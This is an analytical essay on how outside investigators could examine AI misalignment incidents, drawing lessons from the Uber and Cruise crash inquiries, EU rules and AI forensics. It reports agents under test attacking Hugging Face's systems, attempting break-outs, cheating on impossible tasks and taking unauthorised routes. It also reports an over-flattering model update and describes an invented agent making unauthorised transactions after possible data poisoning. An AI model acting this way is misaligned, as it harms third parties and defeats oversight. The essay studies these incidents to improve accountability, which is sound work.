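| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Developer must document the incident and possible remedies | Commission can demand documents and access to the model |
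| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, from the developer; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Relies on the Act |

The code is the only one of these texts that expressly asks for a root-cause analysis, and the developer writes that analysis. This arrangement resembles the system for medical devices and has the same conflict of interest. The 60 days start only when the incident is resolved, so the developer has more than 60 days from when the incident begins. Anthropic needed 48 days from the start of its review to reach its September diagnosis.

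The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An appointed expert could therefore seek a test that a developer did not want, which METR had no power to do at OpenAI.

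The Commission can use these powers to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, but it does not have to explain every serious incident. Its experts would also work for the regulator, so, like the NRC's teams, they would not be fully independent.

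## Which lessons carry over to AI incidents

The argument for giving investigators of AI incidents a broader mandate has three premises. The company under investigation holds most of the evidence. Root causes often precede the final act, which for AI means they lie in training, test design or the organisation. And investigators with little time or a narrow scope don't find those causes. If all three hold for AI, outside reviews need more time, a broader scope and better access than METR's team had at OpenAI.

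Evidence from aircraft and reactors supports these premises, but both differ greatly from AI models. Automated cars are a closer comparison because software makes their driving decisions. Two serious accidents involving them led to investigations under very different terms.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

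The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces the software's decisions almost second by second. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed its response for one second and planned only a gradual slowdown, leaving hard braking to the operator.

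The operator told investigators that she was attending to the car's tablet and that her personal phone was in her purse. But records that police obtained from streaming companies showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the drive, and a camera inside showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The NTSB examined the company as well as the software and the operator, which investigators with a narrower remit could not have done. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division and rarely checked the video of its operators, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its rule on phone use in less than a year. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Arizona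 did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing self-driving cars.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber's decisions fit the definition of a root cause better than the distraction does, because a second operator or working emergency brakes could have prevented this crash and others like it.

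Uber supplied most of the data. The NTSB checked Uber's figures for the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders, and they matched. It could not use those recorders to confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman, so that part of the account depends on Uber's records.

### The two reviews that Cruise commissioned

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that Cruise had not told officials about the dragging.

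Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events of that day and the company's dealings with regulators and the media. It also hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise published the results in January 2024. The lawyers reported to the boards of Cruise and General Motors, so their review was not an independent investigation as defined here.

The lawyers' report on Cruise was still harsh. According to Luu's detailed notes on it, the lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected about 205,000 documents. They found that more than 100 employees knew by the next morning that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise planned to show officials a video rather than describe the dragging, but connection problems interrupted the video in three meetings and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The lawyers blamed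 poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive had resigned and Cruise had dismissed nine executives.

The lawyers' mandate did not include the safety of the cars or of Cruise's engineering processes. They explained why Cruise had failed to inform regulators, but not why it had built a car that would try to pull over with a person underneath. Smart Cities Dive reported that Exponent found the car had not properly detected the pedestrian's position. But Exponent's published analysis was heavily redacted, and the firm is known for working with defendants, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2024). Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether Exponent asked how the pull-over manoeuvre had passed Cruise's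 safety checks.

| | NTSB on Uber | Quinn Emanuel on Cruise | Exponent on Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 months | About three months | Published with the lawyers' report |
| Scope | The crash, the company, and state and federal oversight | What Cruise knew and what it told regulators and the media | Technical cause |
| Access | The car, company data, interviews, phone and streaming records | Internal messages and staff, but no interviews with regulators | Company's own consultant; many details redacted |
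| Causes found | Distracted operator, software limits, weak safety culture, weak state oversight | Poor leadership and misjudged duties to regulators | Car misjudged where the pedestrian was |

The comparison suggests that scope mattered more than time, though the accidents were different, so it is less exact than comparing two inquiries into the same one. The lawyers found organisational causes within months, as the Kemeny Commission had, because the evidence was in messages and people's memories. With another year and the same mandate, they would still have had no reason to examine the engineering. METR's review at OpenAI, by contrast, covered the agents' actions but not the managers'.

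Cruise also lost witnesses while the lawyers were working. Two remote assistance workers had described the collision to the company's own reviewers, but the lawyers learned of this only after Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. One worker then declined an interview, and the other did not reply.

### Who holds the evidence after an AI incident

The developer rarely holds all the evidence about an AI incident. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions against its systems over two and a half days in its own analysis, The Decoder reported. But a victim's records can only show what the agents did on its systems. OpenAI, the developer, had the agents' reasoning, the test they were taking and the data from their training.

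*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the developer has the fastest access to the evidence and also commercial and reputational reasons to settle on an explanation quickly. Anthropic revised its July diagnosis within weeks, which shows that a quick explanation can be wrong even when the company wants to be open.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. Data in the processors' memory may be gone before the next request. The text the model was processing is usually lost too, unless somebody logged it. Model weights (the numbers that training produces) and training data last longest. They are often the best evidence of why a model behaved as it did, and they usually stay with the developer. The first premise therefore holds well for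 AI, especially for causes in training.

### What each level of access can establish

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. Investigators with black-box access see only a system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds logs, instructions and records of the agent's actions. White-box access adds the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it.

They illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an AI agent built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have tampered with its training data, planted a false document among those it consults, or hidden instructions in a message. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be the cause.

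| Access | Investigator in the example | What the investigator can conclude | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | A regulator | The agent gave harmful advice repeatedly; the fault could be in the model or in what it was reading | Low |
| Grey box | The advice firm | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
| White box | The model's developer | The behaviour is linked to corrupted training examples | High |

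The regulator is in a weak position partly because the developer has since updated the model, so any new test would be run on a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to keep a verifiable record of which model version and settings produced each output. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but does not define such a record.

"High" confidence seems too strong for the developer's finding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and do not prove a cause. The developer and the firm also have a stake in the answer, and the firm would probably prefer to blame the model.

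Even white-box access would not show investigators why the developer had failed to screen its training examples, or why the firm let an agent move money with checks that could run correctly and still allow an unauthorised transaction. Investigators need interviews and internal messages to answer these organisational questions, as they did at Uber and Cruise. METR's team at OpenAI had roughly grey-box access and spoke with some staff.

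### How far upstream the causes lie

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from development and include training data, learning methods and the standing instructions a developer gives the model. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent perceives, understands, decides or acts. These errors lead most directly to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors.

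The Hugging Face attack fits this scheme fairly well. The agents made a cognitive error in believing that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. METR reported that this belief came from reading the paper describing the test, which was a contextual factor. The impossible tasks were another contextual factor, and training that had sometimes rewarded cheating was a system factor. The scheme is less useful for analyzing management decisions, such as letting the test continue after an alert.

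Ezell and colleagues say that to test such explanations, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools. Because public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, their paper separates what a report should include from what companies should keep and show investigators on request.

Researchers disagree about which upstream cause matters most. One quoted by Scientific American objected to describing the 2026 incidents as AI "going rogue", because people had built the agents to find software flaws and put them in faulty or permissive environments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, was more worried that agents at several developers kept choosing routes nobody had authorised. A review limited to the agents' final actions could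 not settle whether test design or the models' own tendencies mattered more.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a reason not to assume that training is at fault. A harmful action alone does not prove that a model has bad aims, and researchers who have looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The second premise is therefore a sound reason to investigate training, but a weaker basis for predicting what investigators will find there.

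### The questions METR wants investigators to answer

On 28 July 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which proposed terms for such investigations. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on much narrower terms. The Decoder divides METR's proposed questions into two groups.

The first group concerns what the agents did. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They should also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

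The second group of questions concerns root causes: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause.

OpenAI's terms covered much of the first group and none of the second, which is good evidence for the third premise.

To answer the second group of questions, METR wants investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents, using an AI model to sort the examples. For the deepest investigations, it suggests ablation, in which researchers train a model without certain data and see whether the behaviour changes.

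METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings sooner. Nobody has yet published an outside investigation that answers both groups of questions, so the estimate is untested, though it is consistent with the roughly seven weeks Anthropic took to revise its own diagnosis.

### The advantage of being able to rerun a model

Aviation investigators can test a surviving part, but they can't put the same crew through the same flight again. AI investigators can come closer to repeating an incident if somebody has preserved the model and the environment it ran in, as Anthropic did when it reran its models with edited evidence.

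In an invented example, agents try to break out in 60 of 100 runs when some tasks are impossible and in 10 of 100 when all are solvable. The difference is 50 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance could affect it, is √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100) ≈ 0.057, or about 6 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, and investigators would have experimental evidence that impossible tasks encourage break-outs.

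The Uber investigation used a simpler version of this method. Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking on and varied the woman's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018, and the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors would work perfectly. Even so, the simulations made it possible to test specific remedies, which neither the wreckage nor the recordings alone would have allowed.

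AI agents are harder to rerun faithfully. An agent's behaviour can depend on random choices, software settings, the documents it consults and its tools' responses, so investigators have to preserve these as well as the model. At OpenAI, the agents also influenced each other, and running one alone would not reproduce a message board with 1,200 users. Models may also recognise the rerun as a test, as Anthropic's newer ones did.

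OpenAI gave up this advantage, at least for a time, when it withdrew the main model from research. Some commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong suspected that OpenAI wanted to protect research secrets, but they had no direct evidence. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model, so a later investigation may still be possible. Until then, researchers could test GPT-5.6 Sol, but it played only a small part in the attack and might respond differently. A better arrangement would treat the withdrawn model like wreckage and keep it in a secure facility, closed to ordinary use but available to investigators.

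### Would the findings come too late?

Developers replace AI models within months, whereas an airliner may fly for decades, so a year-long inquiry into an AI incident could end up explaining a model that nobody uses. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and published a summary of its tests of a later model, Opus 5.5, that September.

This is a serious objection to long investigations of one model's quirks. It is weaker when the cause lies in how a company trains, tests or supervises its models, because those practices can outlast any version. Uber's case supports this. The company resumed testing nine months after the crash with new software, two operators in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. NTSB investigators had already told it about problems they had found. When the final report appeared 11 months later, it did not need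 to recommend a software repair. But Arizona still had no process for approving tests, and Uber expected to need four to five years to put a full safety management system in place.

AI investigators could likewise report urgent technical problems within days and keep working on the questions that take longer. The objection is therefore a reason not to wait a year before publishing anything, but it doesn't justify leaving training or management out of the scope.

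### Dangerous secrets, young science and few investigators

Developers also argue that their secrets are both valuable and dangerous to disclose, as Anthropic did when it defended its redactions. A description of how agents broke into a system could help attackers. Publishing Uber's braking rules posed no comparable risk, so the NTSB's practice of disclosing such details doesn't carry over easily to AI incidents.

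But publishing such evidence is much riskier than showing it to a few vetted people. Those people could still leak it or be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Investigators who see training data or run a withdrawn model should expect to work on the developer's premises under strict security.

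The immaturity of the science is a harder objection to answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company knew what it had changed, but could say only that several changes that had each looked useful alone may have combined to cause the problem. Outsiders with the same records might not have explained it any better. Uber's engineers could point to the design choice that made the car wait for a second before responding, but nobody wrote a rule telling OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so investigators have to infer the cause from many training examples and repeated experiments.

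Investigations with wider terms of reference will therefore sometimes end with a finding of "undetermined", as the first 737 rudder inquiry did. Such a finding would still be useful if the investigators listed the explanations they had ruled out and kept the evidence for later. Investigators could also explain much of what happened at OpenAI without this science. They could find out why staff let a test continue after an alert, for example, by using the same methods as Cruise's lawyers.

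Finally, few people can do this work. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that AI forensics lacks the trained investigators and mature tools that computer forensics has, and many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. A version of the NTSB's party system, in which companies lend their engineers to the investigation, could help. The party system worked well at Tempe partly because Volvo understood the car and had different interests from Uber. An AI developer may have no such counterpart, since no other company knows its model as well as it does.

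The shortage of experts is a good reason to reserve full investigations for the most serious incidents, as METR proposes, and to train more people. It does little to justify giving the available experts only six days or keeping them from the questions they are best qualified to answer.
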